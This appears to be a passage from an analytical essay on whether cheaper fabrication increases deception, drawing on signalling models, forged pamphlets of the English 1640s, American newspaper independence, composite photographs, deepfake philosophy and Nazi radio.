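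When credulous citizens have no doubts, the government adds propaganda until the cost of one more unit equals the extra support that unit would bring if nobody expected it. The amount therefore depends on the cost of propaganda, not on whether it works. If the cost rises with the square of the amount, Little's equations imply that the government gains from being able to lie only if the average response across all citizens, credulous or not, is more than half of each exaggeration. The average response is 18% of the exaggeration at m = 0.5, where the government loses, and 53% at m = 0.9, where it gains slightly. Halving the cost of propaganda doubles the loss in the first case and the gain in the second.

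Coordination thus makes manipulation hurt the politician in Edmond and Lu's model but help the government in Little's. The two have different aims, since Edmond and Lu's politician wants citizens to make errors of any kind and Little's government wants their support. The bigger difference, though, is credulity. If no citizens are credulous, those in Little's model do not respond to propaganda, however much they care about conformity, and the propaganda is wasted. In an extension of that model, propaganda can work even if nobody believes the government, as long as some people think that others do.

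Little suggests that the pressure to conform is stronger in authoritarian countries, where people can be punished for not conforming, so the result may not apply to democratic elections with a secret ballot. Little also warns that one can explain almost any political act by assuming that it fools somebody. Laboratory experiments give good evidence that people tend to believe senders with obvious reasons to mislead them, but a model that depends on this credulity also needs evidence about how many people are credulous and about what.

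### Not knowing whom to discount

Voters can correct for a speaker's exaggeration only if they know who is speaking and what that person wants. In *Fake News, Propaganda, and Lies Can Be Pervasive*, Little argues that persuasion is hard partly because audiences usually know this, and partly because they have a lot of other information. If a voter has seen 99 honest reports on a politician, a false one moves the voter's belief only a hundredth of the way toward what it claims.

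Little concedes that fake news is harder to discount, because a made-up story does not identify who invented it. The second protection also depends on false reports staying rare compared with honest ones. Cheaper fabrication threatens both, because it makes anonymous forgery easier for outsiders and can increase the share of false reports that voters see.

Citizens who do not know which sources to distrust may distrust them all. The Becker Friedman Institute describes a model by the economist Konstantin Sonin in which domestic propaganda makes citizens sceptical of all political messages. Sonin's example is the 1959 exhibition of American household goods in Moscow, where his father and many other visitors, used to their own government's lies, assumed that the American kitchen was as fake as the Soviet display. The Soviet government did not need to convince visitors that its own kitchens were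 good, because its lies had also made them disbelieve an honest exhibitor. The acceleration claim rules out this kind of change.

### Regimes that citizens could overthrow

Manipulation can help a government against fully rational citizens when they have to act together. In *Information Manipulation, Coordination and Regime Change* (Edmond 2007), people can overthrow a regime only if enough of them take part. As in the table above, good underlying information does not protect citizens. Propaganda improves the regime's chances of survival if their signals are precise enough, because it exploits the differences between their beliefs.

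Kyriazis and Lou (2025), in *(In)Effectiveness of Signal Jamming in Regime-Change Games*, ask when such manipulation saves regimes that would otherwise fall. In their model, a regime knows its own strength and sends a report that can overstate it. Each citizen sees a noisy version of the report and decides whether to attack. Very strong regimes have no need to exaggerate and very weak ones cannot save themselves, so only those in between exaggerate.

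Their answer turns on the cost of the first small lie. If even a tiny exaggeration costs something per unit, there are three cases:

- When attacking is cheap for citizens, regimes manipulate, but the same regimes fall as would have fallen anyway.
- When attacking is moderately costly, manipulation saves some regimes.
- When attacking is very costly, regimes do not bother to manipulate.

If instead the cost of exaggerating starts at zero and rises gradually, manipulation always saves some regimes. A fall in cost can therefore be harmless if the first lie still costs something, but can eliminate the citizens' only check on the regime if it doesn't. Even when fabrication is free, the first lie still has an exposure cost if being caught in any lie is embarrassing.

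### Paying to check

In the models discussed so far, citizens could only accept or discount the information they were given. Gehlbach, Vorobyev and Shirikov write in *A Model of Censorship and Propaganda* that a government's propaganda works only if citizens believe it, and outside information makes that harder. The government in their model can censor this information, but it also relies on it for its own decisions, so censorship leaves it less informed.

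In *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2025), citizens can pay to find out whether a statement is true. The model assumes that the loss from an error is its square, so someone who thinks the statement has probability μ of being true expects to gain μ(1 − μ) from checking it. People therefore check most when they are least certain, since the gain is 0.25 for someone who is completely unsure and 0.09 for someone who is 90% confident.

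The paper's main result is that cheaper checking leads a sender to release vaguer public information, because bold claims invite scrutiny. As checking gets cheaper still, the sender turns to falsifying outcomes and finally to repression. In models of a single listener, by contrast, the sender may disclose more to make checking unnecessary. The main result is hard to rely on, though, because in the paper's formula the sender's payoff is highest when the public is certain of the truth, however cheap checking is. The move towards vagueness would therefore have to come entirely from the added requirement that verifiable claims be truthful.

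The simple forging example shows more clearly what checking does. When forging cost only 1, the audience believed 2 of the 20 genuine items, and the value of the evidence to the audience fell from 20 to zero. Suppose the audience can now verify any item's authenticity at a cost of 0.1.

Readers then believe one item in ten outright and check the rest, which is just enough to make forging unprofitable on average. About 2 forgeries appear instead of 20. Readers believe every genuine item, either at once or after a check, and the evidence is worth 17.8 to them after subtracting the cost of checking. If forging cost 8 instead of 1, readers would check a fifth of the items instead of nine-tenths, and the evidence would still be worth 17.8.

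When checking is affordable, the cost of making a forgery therefore makes almost no difference to citizens. The cost of checking matters a great deal, because at 0.5 or more nobody checks and the audience goes back to believing 2 genuine items out of 20. A single voter will usually find checking not worth the effort, since one vote rarely decides anything and verifying a video can take an evening. A newspaper that checks once for a hundred thousand readers can justify the effort, provided that readers have reason to trust it. Fakes that take an expert a week to expose, rather than a reader a minute, can therefore do more damage than fakes that are merely cheaper to make.

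## What happened when printing became cheap?

English readers in the early 1640s had no quick way to check a pamphlet's claims, because news travelled slowly over bad roads. The number of pamphlets also rose suddenly. English printers issued 2,177 titles in 1641, more than in any earlier year, and 4,188 in 1642, a total not matched until the eighteenth century. Clegg (2009), in *The end of censorship*, takes these figures from the historian David Cressy. Rutgers University Libraries' *Pamphlet Wars* gives a slightly lower count, in which the total for 1641 was more than three times that for 1639.

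The fall in cost was largely legal, since nobody had invented a better press. For about a century the Crown had controlled printing together with the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers and booksellers. *De facto freedom, de facto authority* (Mendle, 1995) dates the collapse of this partnership to 1641. Printers no longer had to get a text past a censor, which made distribution cheaper, and they had less reason to fear punishment, which lowered the exposure cost. Most historians think that the end of censorship caused the boom, but Clegg notes that some specialists in the book trade disagree, and a country sliding into civil war would probably have wanted more news anyway.

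Printed letters were already easy to forge. Forging a handwritten letter requires imitating the hand and the seal, but readers of a printed letter see only type. English printers could have invented royal letters at any time since the 1470s, so if such forgeries multiplied only when controls collapsed, the controls had probably been holding forgers back.

### Forged letters and invented speeches

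In March 1642 the House of Lords questioned John Bond, who had invented a letter from the Queen in Holland to Charles I in York. Bond pleaded that he was "a poor Scholar" with nothing else to live on, and said the printer, John Wilson, had talked him into it by promising it would be profitable. The Lords made Bond stand in the pillory on two successive days, wearing a paper describing him as a contriver of libels, while the hangman burned copies of the letter beside him. They were unsure whether the law allowed any punishment for printing such a letter, so they asked the judges. A week earlier the Lords had ordered the burning of another forged letter, after the Dutch ambassador complained that it insulted the Prince of Orange.

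Bond was one of many people in the sensational print trade, which Mendle describes as depending on unruly members of the Stationers' Company, outsiders, street hawkers and young writers, several of them Cambridge drop-outs. Even punishment in the pillory gave them material to sell. Later in 1642 Bond published another pamphlet, *The poets recantation*, which offered Parliament a "penitent submission".

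Established politicians also forged documents. In the winter of 1642–3, as peace talks approached, a faction in Parliament around John Pym wanted to continue the war. White (2019) attributes a series of fake royalist speeches, letters and declarations to activists on this side. In one speech, printed in January 1643, the Earl of Dorset advises the King to "seem to yeeld" to Parliament's demands and take back the concessions later. Neither Dorset nor any other royal councillor gave this speech. Somebody had copied it almost word for word from a manuscript of the late 1630s about a rebellion in Scotland, changing little more than the place and the supposed speaker, who in the manuscript was the Duke of Lennox.

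White thinks the war party chose forgery because a document could serve as evidence, while an ordinary pamphlet could only make an allegation. Its own accusations were close to cheap talk, but a speech attributed to one of the King's councillors seemed to come from someone with no reason to damage the King. Royalists did the same in 1643, when William Chillingworth wrote a petition in the name of the citizens of London that denounced Parliament.

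Newsbooks, the small pamphlets that reported current events, also printed falsehoods. *Fake news* (Young 2016) gives the example of *Mercurius Bellicus*, which announced the King's death in May 1648, about eight months before his execution. Some errors were honest, since it could be hard to tell who had won a battle. But Young argues that publishers could also lie because newsbooks were short-lived. Few titles lasted more than a couple of years, so a publisher caught lying under one name had little to lose and could start again under another.

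### Attempts to restore trust

Readers could soon buy a guide to the fakes. In *The poets knavery discouered* (1642), J. B. promised to expose "above three hundred lyes" from the previous year, so that buyers could tell them from real books. Mendle identifies J. B. as John Bond and reports that most of the false pamphlets in the guide can be traced. Three hundred is a satirist's round number, but if each lie was a separate title, about one in seven titles printed in 1641 was false. That is too few to justify distrusting print in general, though the share was presumably much higher for some kinds of pamphlet, such as royal letters and reports of the rebellion in Ireland. One 1641 publication about Ireland was presented as "No Pamphlet, But a Detestation Against All Such Pamphlets".

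People with genuine texts had to make them look different from false ones. *The Printing of Parliamentary Speeches November 1640–July 1642* (Cromartie 1990) reports that by February 1642 booksellers had sold more than 100 speeches attributed to 45 members of Parliament. Some were invented, and others were unauthorised versions of real speeches. Oliver St John's speech, for example, circulated in both authorised and unauthorised editions. Most of these pamphlets named the printer. A name can make a text more credible because readers and officials know whom to blame, but only if printers suffer when they print lies. The House of Commons tried to ensure this in July 1641 by making Stationers responsible for knowing who had written or supplied their texts.

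Parliament complained of "false, forged, scandalous" pamphlets in *An Ordinance for the Regulating of Printing* (June 1643). It admitted that its earlier orders had had little or no effect, because so many people had set up private presses "in corners" that nobody could find them all. The ordinance required every publication to have a licence, an entry in the Stationers' register and the printer's name, and it allowed officers to break down doors to search for illegal presses.

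Requiring the printer's name and an entry in the register was sensible, because it made lies easier to trace. The licensing rule served Parliament's own interests, since a licence showed only that Parliament's licensers had approved the text. Parliament's own war party had been forging speeches a few months earlier, so that approval did not guarantee truth. The ordinance also protected the Stationers' profitable monopolies, and critics such as the poet John Milton saw little difference between it and the royal censorship of 1637. Mendle judges the ordinance only partly successful.

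A regular title with loyal buyers would have been a better guarantee of accuracy, because its owner would have had something to lose by printing falsehoods. The newsbooks of the 1640s rarely lasted long enough to provide that guarantee, but American newspapers eventually did.

### When readers are worth more than a bribe

For most of the nineteenth century, American newspapers openly served political parties, which paid them in government printing contracts, official jobs and sometimes cash. In *The Rise of the Fourth Estate*, Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin (2006) try to explain why so many later stopped.

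Their model newspaper may find a story that damages the party it favours. P loyal readers buy the paper whatever it prints, and C others buy it only if it contains a new story. Each copy brings in advertising revenue a and costs c to print, so carrying the story earns the paper an extra C(a − c). The story also has a political value to the paper of rθ. Here θ is negative for stories that hurt the favoured side, and r measures how much the paper gains from helping that side, whether through bribes or through the owner's own satisfaction. The paper prints the story if

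C(a − c) + rθ > 0

and therefore suppresses only stories with θ below −C(a − c)/r.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 extra people would buy the newspaper to read about a scandal, that each copy earns half a cent in profit, and that the party would pay $80 to keep the story out. Printing the story earns $50, so the newspaper takes the bribe. If the city grows and the story attracts 20,000 extra buyers, printing it earns $100 and the bribe is too small. Cheaper newsprint has the same effect if it raises the profit to one cent a copy. Both changes also make it worth hiring more reporters, since each story brings in more money.

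This result holds only if the bribe grows more slowly than the profit from readers. A politician might well pay more to silence a paper with twice the audience, and for a bribe of $160, the larger paper in the example would still suppress the scandal.

The model also assumes that newspapers cannot fabricate stories. This is a serious limitation here, because the model explains when a paper will hide a true story but not when it will invent a false one. To extend the example, suppose an invented story attracts 10,000 extra buyers for one day and has a one in ten chance of exposure, after which 1,000 regular readers stop buying the paper. On average, a paper that expects to publish for another 300 days loses 30,000 sales, three times what it gained. A newsbook that will fold in 20 days loses only 2,000, so it gains sales overall by printing the lie.

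Cheaper printing does not change either decision, because it raises the profit on the copies gained and on the copies lost by the same proportion. It does raise the amount a party must pay the long-lived paper to print the lie. That paper loses 20,000 sales overall, so the party has to offer more than $100 when each copy earns half a cent and more than $200 when each earns one cent.

All this depends on readers leaving when they discover a lie, which they don't always do. The *New York Sun* was one of the first penny papers, which sold for a cent when most others cost six. In August 1835 it ran articles claiming that the astronomer John Herschel had seen animals and winged people on the moon. The hoax did the paper no lasting harm, presumably because readers found it entertaining and had lost nothing by believing it. A large market doesn't always reward accuracy. But in 1872 the *Sun*, by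 then under different management, exposed one of the biggest political scandals of the century.

### How newspapers changed between 1870 and 1920

Gentzkow and colleagues collected data on daily newspapers in 152 large American cities. Their broad definition of an independent paper includes papers that called themselves "independent-Republican" or "independent-Democratic".

| Large American cities | 1870 | 1920 |
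|---|---|---|
| Independent share of daily papers | 11% | 62% |
| Independent share of circulation | 26% | 73% |
| Daily copies per resident | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| Cities with daily papers but no independent one | 78% | 15% |

Papers that called themselves simply independent made up 40% of dailies in 1920, so the increase is still large when only they are counted. The price of newsprint, adjusted for inflation, fell by about four-fifths between 1870 and 1910 as paper mills switched from rags to wood pulp. A year's subscription to the average reader's paper cost about $72 in 1880 and $33 in 1920, in early-1980s dollars.

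Newspapers also came to use the word "slander" less often relative to "January", which the researchers chose as a neutral comparison. "Slander" appeared about a twelfth as often as "January" in the 1850s and a thirtieth as often by the 1920s. These counts come mostly from small-town papers, while the figures on independence come from large cities, so the two sets of figures don't cover the same newspapers.

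Gentzkow and colleagues compared newspaper coverage of two scandals, one of which involved Crédit Mobilier, a construction company for the Union Pacific Railroad. Congressman Oakes Ames had let influential politicians buy its shares very cheaply. In September 1872, during the presidential campaign, the *Sun* published a letter in which Ames listed the recipients, almost all of them Republicans. The researchers read the coverage in seventeen newspapers, eight of which supported the Republican president, Ulysses Grant. Four of those eight alluded to the letter but did not report it that month, and the other four reported it about two weeks late. Articles in the pro-Grant papers used "lie" or a synonym 1.6 times on average in the first two paragraphs, compared with 0.3 times in Democratic and anti-Grant papers. The *Albany Evening Journal* wrote, "The libel was invented by knaves but it is retailed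 by fools." The House of Representatives later censured Ames.

The Teapot Dome scandal began in April 1922 with news that the interior secretary, Albert Fall, had approved leases of the navy's oil reserves to private companies. Fall had taken money from the oil men, and a court later convicted him of accepting a bribe. This time the researchers found almost no accusations of lying and almost no editorial "we" in the news columns. But some papers still hid bad news. Republican papers in Albany, Philadelphia and Waterbury printed nothing about the leases for more than two weeks, and three others reported only one of the eight main facts. Their silence mattered less than it would have in 1872, because most city readers could now buy an independent paper.

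Part of the reason newspapers were calmer about the second scandal may be that it broke as a report about a lease, whereas the first broke as an accusation of bribery two months before a presidential election. But newspapers hardly used such language in January 1924 either, when evidence of the payments to Fall came out.

### Cheap printing or advertising?

Gentzkow and colleagues cannot separate the effects of cheaper production, larger cities, more competition and more advertising, because all four happened together. They do find that independent papers gained most in the cities that grew fastest. They estimate that population growth accounts for about a third of the rise in the independent share of circulation, and they presume that falling costs, advertising and other factors account for the rest.

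The best separate evidence is for advertising. Petrova's *Newspapers and Parties* (2009) found that American papers between 1880 and 1885 were more likely to be independent where local advertising rates were higher, and that new papers there were more likely to start out independent. Independence might have caused the high rates instead, if advertisers paid more to appear in independent papers. To rule this out, Petrova used local rules in Massachusetts that restricted outdoor advertising and handbills. The rules followed a public scandal in 1873, when a patent-medicine company painted its slogan on a rock near Niagara Falls. Such rules affect what newspapers can charge advertisers but have no obvious connection with party politics. Using these rules, Petrova found the same result.

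Petrova also found that more advertising money did not always lead to more independent papers. County capitals had fewer independent papers than other towns in the same county, although they were larger on average and had higher advertising rates. They also had more official printing work to award. The city of Brooklyn could pay up to $100,000 (about $1.5 million in 2000 dollars) to four partisan papers for publishing its laws. New papers were more likely to be partisan if they started in a presidential election year.

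The evidence on higher levels of government is different. *Do Newspapers Serve the State?* (Gentzkow et al., 2015) compared newspapers before and after state governments changed hands between 1869 and 1928, and found no sign that the party in power altered the partisan make-up of the press, except in the South during Reconstruction. This fits poorly with the idea that government bribes kept newspapers partisan. Perhaps patronage mattered mainly in city and county governments, where Petrova found it, or many owners and readers liked partisan newspapers.

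Petrova's results also cast doubt on the simplest commercial explanation, that papers became independent to attract more readers, because independent weeklies had smaller circulations than partisan ones. Some may have served a minority that the party papers ignored, and some editors may have preferred to write what they liked once advertising could pay for their papers.

Cheap printing still contributed, because it made a mass audience possible and that audience attracted advertisers. In 1851 a copy of the *New York Times* sold for a cent and used about a cent's worth of paper, so sales left nothing to pay reporters. But cheap printing had very different results in the 1640s, when few publishers had a durable business to protect. It probably mattered more that newspapers became valuable long-term assets, paid for by advertisers who wanted a large and regular readership. That arrangement did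 not carry over neatly to online publishing.

Honest reporting became cheaper at the same time as printing. In the early nineteenth century, a Boston paper waited about a month for news from New Orleans. The telegraph cut that delay to almost nothing, and papers shared the expense through the Associated Press, which New York publishers founded in 1848. Generative AI may not bring the same help, because the ability to invent events does not help reporters cover real ones.

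### Partisanship and deception

Party affiliation is a poor measure of lying. A newspaper that calls itself Republican at least tells readers which way to correct for its slant, unlike one that hides its loyalty. Gentzkow and colleagues acknowledge that many nominally independent papers were sometimes extremely biased. Petrova argues that independent and partisan papers differed mainly in whether a party controlled their coverage, not in how biased they were.

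Heated language is no better as a measure of deception, because a newspaper's tone doesn't show whether its stories are true. The Republican papers of 1922 misled their readers by leaving a story out. The word "slander" may also have declined partly because tastes changed, since "honest" became rarer in books decades before it did in newspapers. The strongest evidence that deception declined comes from the coverage of the two scandals, because the researchers compared what newspapers printed with what had happened. But that evidence concerns the suppression of true stories. None of these studies counted invented stories, so they cannot show whether American newspapers fabricated less in 1920 than in 1870.

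### Liars, readers and honest printers

Cheap printing changed who found lying worthwhile in England. Bond had no party or office behind him, and he forged a royal letter because a printer could sell it. This counts against the idea that cheaper communication only helps existing liars work faster. But Bond's opportunity came from weak enforcement and an eager market, so his case doesn't show that cheaper fabrication has the same effect. In America, the newcomers were mostly publishers who wanted to be independent. Between 1870 and 1910, 227 independent dailies started in the large cities, while a net 82 existing papers became independent.

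It is harder to tell whether English readers came to trust printed letters less, because nobody measured their beliefs. But forgers kept imitating such letters, which they had no reason to do if readers ignored them. The Dorset speech appeared a year or so after the guide to three hundred lies. In 1656 the royalist Edward Hyde published an attack on Oliver Cromwell's government in the voice of a disillusioned parliamentarian. Many readers thought the politician Henry Vane had written it, and Hyde's authorship stayed hidden until somebody found the manuscript in the nineteenth century. In 1688 a printed letter described a Catholic plot to blow up the town of Bury St Edmunds, but Young found no trace of the plot in the town's records. Printed letters evidently still persuaded some readers. Readers may never have become more sceptical, or they may have become more sceptical but still believed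 often enough to make forgery worthwhile.

The evidence that honest publishers changed their signals is much better. English politicians issued authorised texts of their speeches, and American newspapers began to advertise their independence, which Gentzkow and colleagues describe as a valued asset by 1920. Calling a newspaper independent costs nothing, so readers could learn something from the label only if a paper that abused it stood to lose their business, which by 1920 was worth a great deal of money.

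## What happened when photographs and radio became cheap to make and spread?

Photography is a closer precedent for generative AI than the printing press, because it made fabrication easier. The press made forged letters easier to copy but not much easier to forge. Before photography, anyone who wanted a picture of an event that never happened needed an artist, and viewers knew that artists could draw whatever they liked. With a camera, scissors and paste, a competent photographer could make a fake that looked like a mechanical record.

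### Early composites

Photographers first combined pictures to correct a technical flaw, not to deceive. Early negatives were so sensitive to blue light that skies came out overexposed. Many landscape photographers therefore added a sky from a second negative, and some used the same clouds repeatedly. The same method could also show people in places where they had never been.

Eugène Appert, a portrait photographer, made composite photographs after the fall of the Paris Commune, the revolutionary government that held the city in the spring of 1871. *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (Habgood-Coote, 2023) describes his procedure. Appert photographed the real streets and, separately, posed actors. He then replaced the actors' heads with those of known communards, pasted the figures onto the street scenes and painted over the joins. One print was presented as showing the massacre of a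 group of Dominicans at half past four on 26 May. The series sold widely as prints and postcards. It is unclear how many buyers believed the pictures, but a historian in the 1930s still took them for real photographs of staged events.

Appert was selling prints, much as John Bond was selling a forged royal letter in 1642, so the new technique brought in at least one deceiver from outside high politics. Newspapers soon altered photographs too. Until the 1880s they could print only handmade copies of photographs, and many kept retouching the images after they could print them directly. "Everybody fakes", the editor of a photography magazine wrote in 1898. That year, film-makers used toy boats to fake footage of naval battles in the Spanish-American War.

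### Senator Tydings and the Communist leader

An unusually well-documented composite photograph appeared in a Maryland Senate campaign in 1950. Senator Millard Tydings, a Democrat, had chaired an inquiry into Senator Joseph McCarthy's charge that Communists were working in the State Department, and Earl Browder, a Communist leader, had testified. Shortly before the election, supporters of Tydings's Republican opponent, John Marshall Butler, distributed a four-page tabloid with the composite, which showed Tydings listening attentively to Browder at close range.

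The Senate Committee on Rules and Administration's *Maryland Senatorial Election of 1950* (1951) explains how staff at the Washington *Times-Herald* made the picture. They took a 1938 photograph of Tydings listening to election returns and a 1950 photograph of Browder, reversed Browder so that the two men faced each other, trimmed the pictures and fitted them together, and photographed the result. Genuine photographs showed both men at the hearings, but none showed them close enough together. The caption called the picture a composite, but the committee thought viewers would at first sight take it for a real photograph.

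Fabrication was a tiny part of the campaign's cost. The newspaper charged $1,440 for writing, composing and printing 500,000 copies, or less than a third of a cent each. Producing the whole tabloid therefore took less than 2% of the more than $75,000 the campaign spent. Campaign workers delivered 169,000 copies by hand and mailed another 134,206, about one copy for every two people who voted. Most of the rest went to the city dump or were sold as waste paper, so delivery seems to have limited the campaign more than production did.

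The people responsible had also reduced the harm they would face if exposed. A lawyer checked the tabloid for libel, and the masthead listed a group of about six people, the Young Democrats for Butler, as its publisher. The group's chairman first saw the tabloid after it had been distributed. Butler's campaign manager later pleaded guilty to breaking Maryland's rules on reporting campaign money, but nobody lost office over the picture. Butler kept the Senate seat, partly because the Senate had no rule against defamatory campaigning.

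Butler won by 43,111 votes. The committee concluded that the tabloid had "some effect" but did not decide the election by itself. Tydings largely agreed in an interview a few days after losing, mainly blaming a bitter Democratic primary for governor and ranking the propaganda second. Jenner (1951) reprinted the interview in *Maryland Senatorial Election of 1950*, as part of a Republican dissent from the committee's report. The official totals in the Maryland State Archives' *Maryland Manual, 1951-52* give Tydings's explanation some support. The Democratic governor, who was not in the photograph, lost by about 94,000 votes, more than twice Tydings's margin. But without the attacks, a senator with 24 years in office might well have run further ahead of an unpopular governor.

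A better comparison uses the vote that each candidate would normally have received. In *Red Scare?*, Berinsky and Lenz (2014) estimated this from county and state election results across the twentieth century and found little evidence that McCarthy's attacks changed election outcomes. Maryland is a partial exception. According to a summary by Good Authority, McCarthy campaigned in twelve Senate races in 1950 and 1952, and Maryland's was one of only three in which the Democrat seems to have been hurt by it. The Maryland estimate covers everything McCarthy's side did, including the tabloid's false story that Tydings's committee had held up arms for Korea, so no one can separate out the effect of one picture in the corner of the back page. Time reported that Tydings lost chiefly because he was accused of whitewashing the inquiry.

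The defeat had a clearer effect on other politicians. It "made Joe a power", according to Time's *Weighed in the Balance*, and senators who disliked McCarthy's methods stopped criticising them in public. Berinsky and Lenz think these senators misread the results. If so, the campaign had more effect through politicians who overestimated its influence on voters than through the voters themselves.

The acceleration claim fits this case well. Staff at a daily newspaper made the composite for a tabloid to which McCarthy's office had contributed other material, and both the newspaper and the senator could have attacked Tydings without the composite. The main response was legal. The committee wanted Congress to ban deceptive composites, including voice recordings and films, in campaigns, and Maryland had already changed its own law. Such laws increase the penalty for getting caught without making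 fakes more expensive to produce.

### Why courts want a witness

Long before 1950, American judges had to decide what a photograph proved. In 1869 William Mumler stood trial in New York over "spirit photographs", which used multiple exposures to show customers with their dead relatives. The *New York World* asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" It raised concerns about ruined reputations and confused historians that writers on deepfakes also raise now.

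Thirteen years later, Georgia's highest court had no such doubts when it let a jury see a photograph of a murder victim's slashed throat. Chief Justice James Jackson reasoned that the picture would be more accurate than witnesses' memories, according to Cabinet magazine. He could not imagine "a more impartial and truthful witness than the sun", as quoted in the University of Virginia's *Photographs furnish evidence*.

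The law gave photographs less weight than Jackson's praise would suggest. The legal scholar Jennifer Mnookin explains in the University of Virginia's *Photographic Evidence* that someone familiar with the scene, such as the photographer, must testify that the photograph represents it accurately. In a 1998 article, Mnookin argued that judges arrived at this rule by treating photographs like maps or diagrams, which help a witness explain something but prove nothing alone.

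The rule makes forgery riskier, because the other side can cross-examine the witness and the state can prosecute them for perjury if they lie. It also prevents honest people from using a genuine photograph if nobody who knows the scene will vouch for it. Courts later relaxed the rule for automatic cameras, such as those in banks, and accepted testimony about how the equipment worked instead.

Judges already required a witness for drawings and applied the same rule to photographs. The rule protected against fakes before most courts had encountered one, so its timing counts against treating it as a case of honest speakers needing a new signal. Despite the rule, American lawyers have used photographs frequently in court since the 1880s.

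### Did faking ever destroy trust in photographs?

Habgood-Coote uses this history to argue against the idea that deepfakes will make it impossible to know anything from recordings. The philosopher Regina Rini had argued that recordings act as a backstop for what people say. A recording can correct a false statement, and speakers are more careful when they know they may be recorded. Rini thinks this works because viewers can learn from a recording without trusting whoever made it, as if they were seeing the event in person. Once fakes are possible, viewers have to trust the maker.

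Habgood-Coote replies that viewers always depended on other people. Someone who reads a thermometer relies on those who designed, made and maintained it, even without knowing who they are. In the same way, a news photograph is reliable when the people who take, edit and publish photographs follow good rules and punish those who break them. American newspapers developed such rules after the period when faking was widespread. In the 1880s "fake" was a neutral word for adding colour to a story. By the late 1890s reporters were using it as an insult, and press photographers later used it against colleagues who manipulated pictures. Serious newspapers treated fakes as misconduct, though the New York *Evening Graphic* was still illustrating scandals with staged and composite pictures in the 1920s.

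Digital editing then made manipulation much easier. In 1985 the *Whole Earth Review* put a fake UFO on its cover and announced the end of photography as evidence of anything. Newsrooms still gave up film, and readers went on trusting news photographs. Habgood-Coote quotes the philosopher Dominic Lopes, who explains this trust by the punishment professionals face for manipulating such pictures. This may be the closest the history of photography comes to a case where faking became easier and little else changed. As the signalling models predict for senders with a reputation to lose, the penalty for being caught replaced the difficulty of faking as the deterrent.

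The rules of press photography worked because they applied to a fairly small profession whose members wanted to stay in it. A newspaper can dismiss a photographer who breaks the rules, but no one has that power over an anonymous account, so the success of those rules is only limited reassurance about deepfakes. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, suggests that the wide availability of deepfake technology may matter more than the quality of its products, and the history of press photography supports this.

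Part of Habgood-Coote's case is also weaker now, because it relies on the deepfakes of 2022 being crude and laborious to make. In one video of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, the head sat off-centre on the neck. By 2025, Cavedon-Taylor described competent deepfakes as nearly indistinguishable from genuine recordings.

Habgood-Coote does accept that deepfakes make video less reliable, but sees this as a change of degree, because editors already cut footage misleadingly and present it out of context. Don Fallis, in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), likewise thinks that videos carry less information as fakes spread, and considers this a serious threat. A change of degree in the cost of forgery can still have an abrupt effect. In the earlier example, a fall from 12 to 8 made the evidence worthless to its audience.

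Cardiff University's *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Problems of Safe Belief* adds that even a correct belief may fall short of knowledge. Its title refers to a philosophers' example in which someone drives through an area full of barn fronts with nothing behind them, happens to look at the only real barn, and believes it is a barn. The driver is right only by luck, and so is someone who watches a genuine video among many perfect fakes and believes it.

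The history therefore supports Habgood-Coote's argument for pictures printed in newspapers or shown in court, but it provides much less evidence about a clip from a stranger. It also doesn't show whether readers in the 1890s trusted photographs less after learning about retouching, because nobody surveyed them. Experiments on deepfake video can test directly whether learning about fakes reduces trust.

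### Who controlled the radio

Radio made distribution cheaper, since a station could reach one more listener at no extra cost. But there were few transmitters, and in Germany the state controlled them, so the government gained a bigger audience and its opponents did not.

Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) studied radio's political effects in *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*. Reception depended on the terrain and on the location and power of transmitters, so the researchers could compare places with stronger and weaker signals. The Nazis won 2.6% of the national vote in 1928, 18.3% in 1930 and 37.3% in July 1932. During the period when the Weimar government's stations carried news favourable to it, the Nazi vote grew more slowly in places with access to radio.

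Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and gained control of the stations. In the election five weeks later, when the Nazis won 43.9%, the effect of radio had reversed. This is strong evidence that broadcasting mattered, because the audience and equipment were largely the same and the main change was what the stations broadcast. Nazi intimidation also influenced that election, but it would explain the reversal only if it was worse where reception was better.

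Radio later helped the Nazis recruit party members, and it encouraged ordinary people to denounce Jews to the authorities and commit antisemitic acts. Antisemitic broadcasts worked best in places with a long history of antisemitism and backfired in places with little such history.

This result partly supports the demand-side argument of Simon, Altay and Mercier, since the listeners most open to the message responded most. It also fits the view, which *From Panic to Policy* attributes to the sociologist Joseph Klapper, that media mostly reinforce existing attitudes. But demand cannot explain why radio hurt the Nazis in one period and helped them in the next, because that depended on who ran the stations.

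In Germany, radio gave one group of liars, once they were in power, an audience that no rival could reach, whereas cheap printing in England had brought many new liars into politics. It is also unclear whether German listeners adjusted how much they trusted what they heard. Where the broadcasts backfired, people may have judged them false, or they may have believed some of the claims and been disgusted by the people making them. The study measures persuasion, and persuasive broadcasts need not be deceptive, so its results, especially those on the Weimar period, are weak evidence about lying.

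Honest broadcasters had to find ways to be believed. During the Second World War, the BBC reported British defeats in its German-language programmes, partly so that listeners would trust its other news. Admitting defeats was a credible sign of honesty because a station that cared only about morale would have left them out.

### The corpse factory

British broadcasters had reason to worry about credibility. In April 1917 *The Times* and the *Daily Mail* had reported that Germany was boiling down its own dead soldiers for fat. A German newspaper had mentioned a *Kadaververwertungsanstalt*, a carcass-processing plant, and *Kadaver* normally means an animal's body. In 1925 American newspapers reported that John Charteris, a wartime head of British army intelligence, had boasted of starting the story by switching the captions on two photographs, one of dead horses and one of dead soldiers. Charteris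 denied it. That December the foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, told the House of Commons that the government accepted Germany's statement that the story had no foundation.

Anyone can switch captions or mistranslate a word for free, so cheaper fabrication did not cause this episode. It is relevant because audiences became too skeptical after the exposure. German troops had killed about 6,500 civilians in Belgium and France in 1914, but between the wars many people in Britain and America came to think of atrocity stories in general as propaganda.

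Historians often argue that this made people slower to believe reports of the Holocaust. The best evidence comes from inside the British government. In August 1943 Victor Cavendish-Bentinck, who chaired the Joint Intelligence Committee, objected to a draft Allied declaration that mentioned gas chambers in Poland. He wrote that the reports reminded him of the corpse-fat story, which had been a lie and had led people to dismiss true accounts of German crimes. The old falsehood affected how a senior official read a true report, and it contributed to the Allies' decision to remove the reference to gas chambers. But he accepted that Germany was trying to destroy the Jews and doubted only that there was enough evidence about the method.

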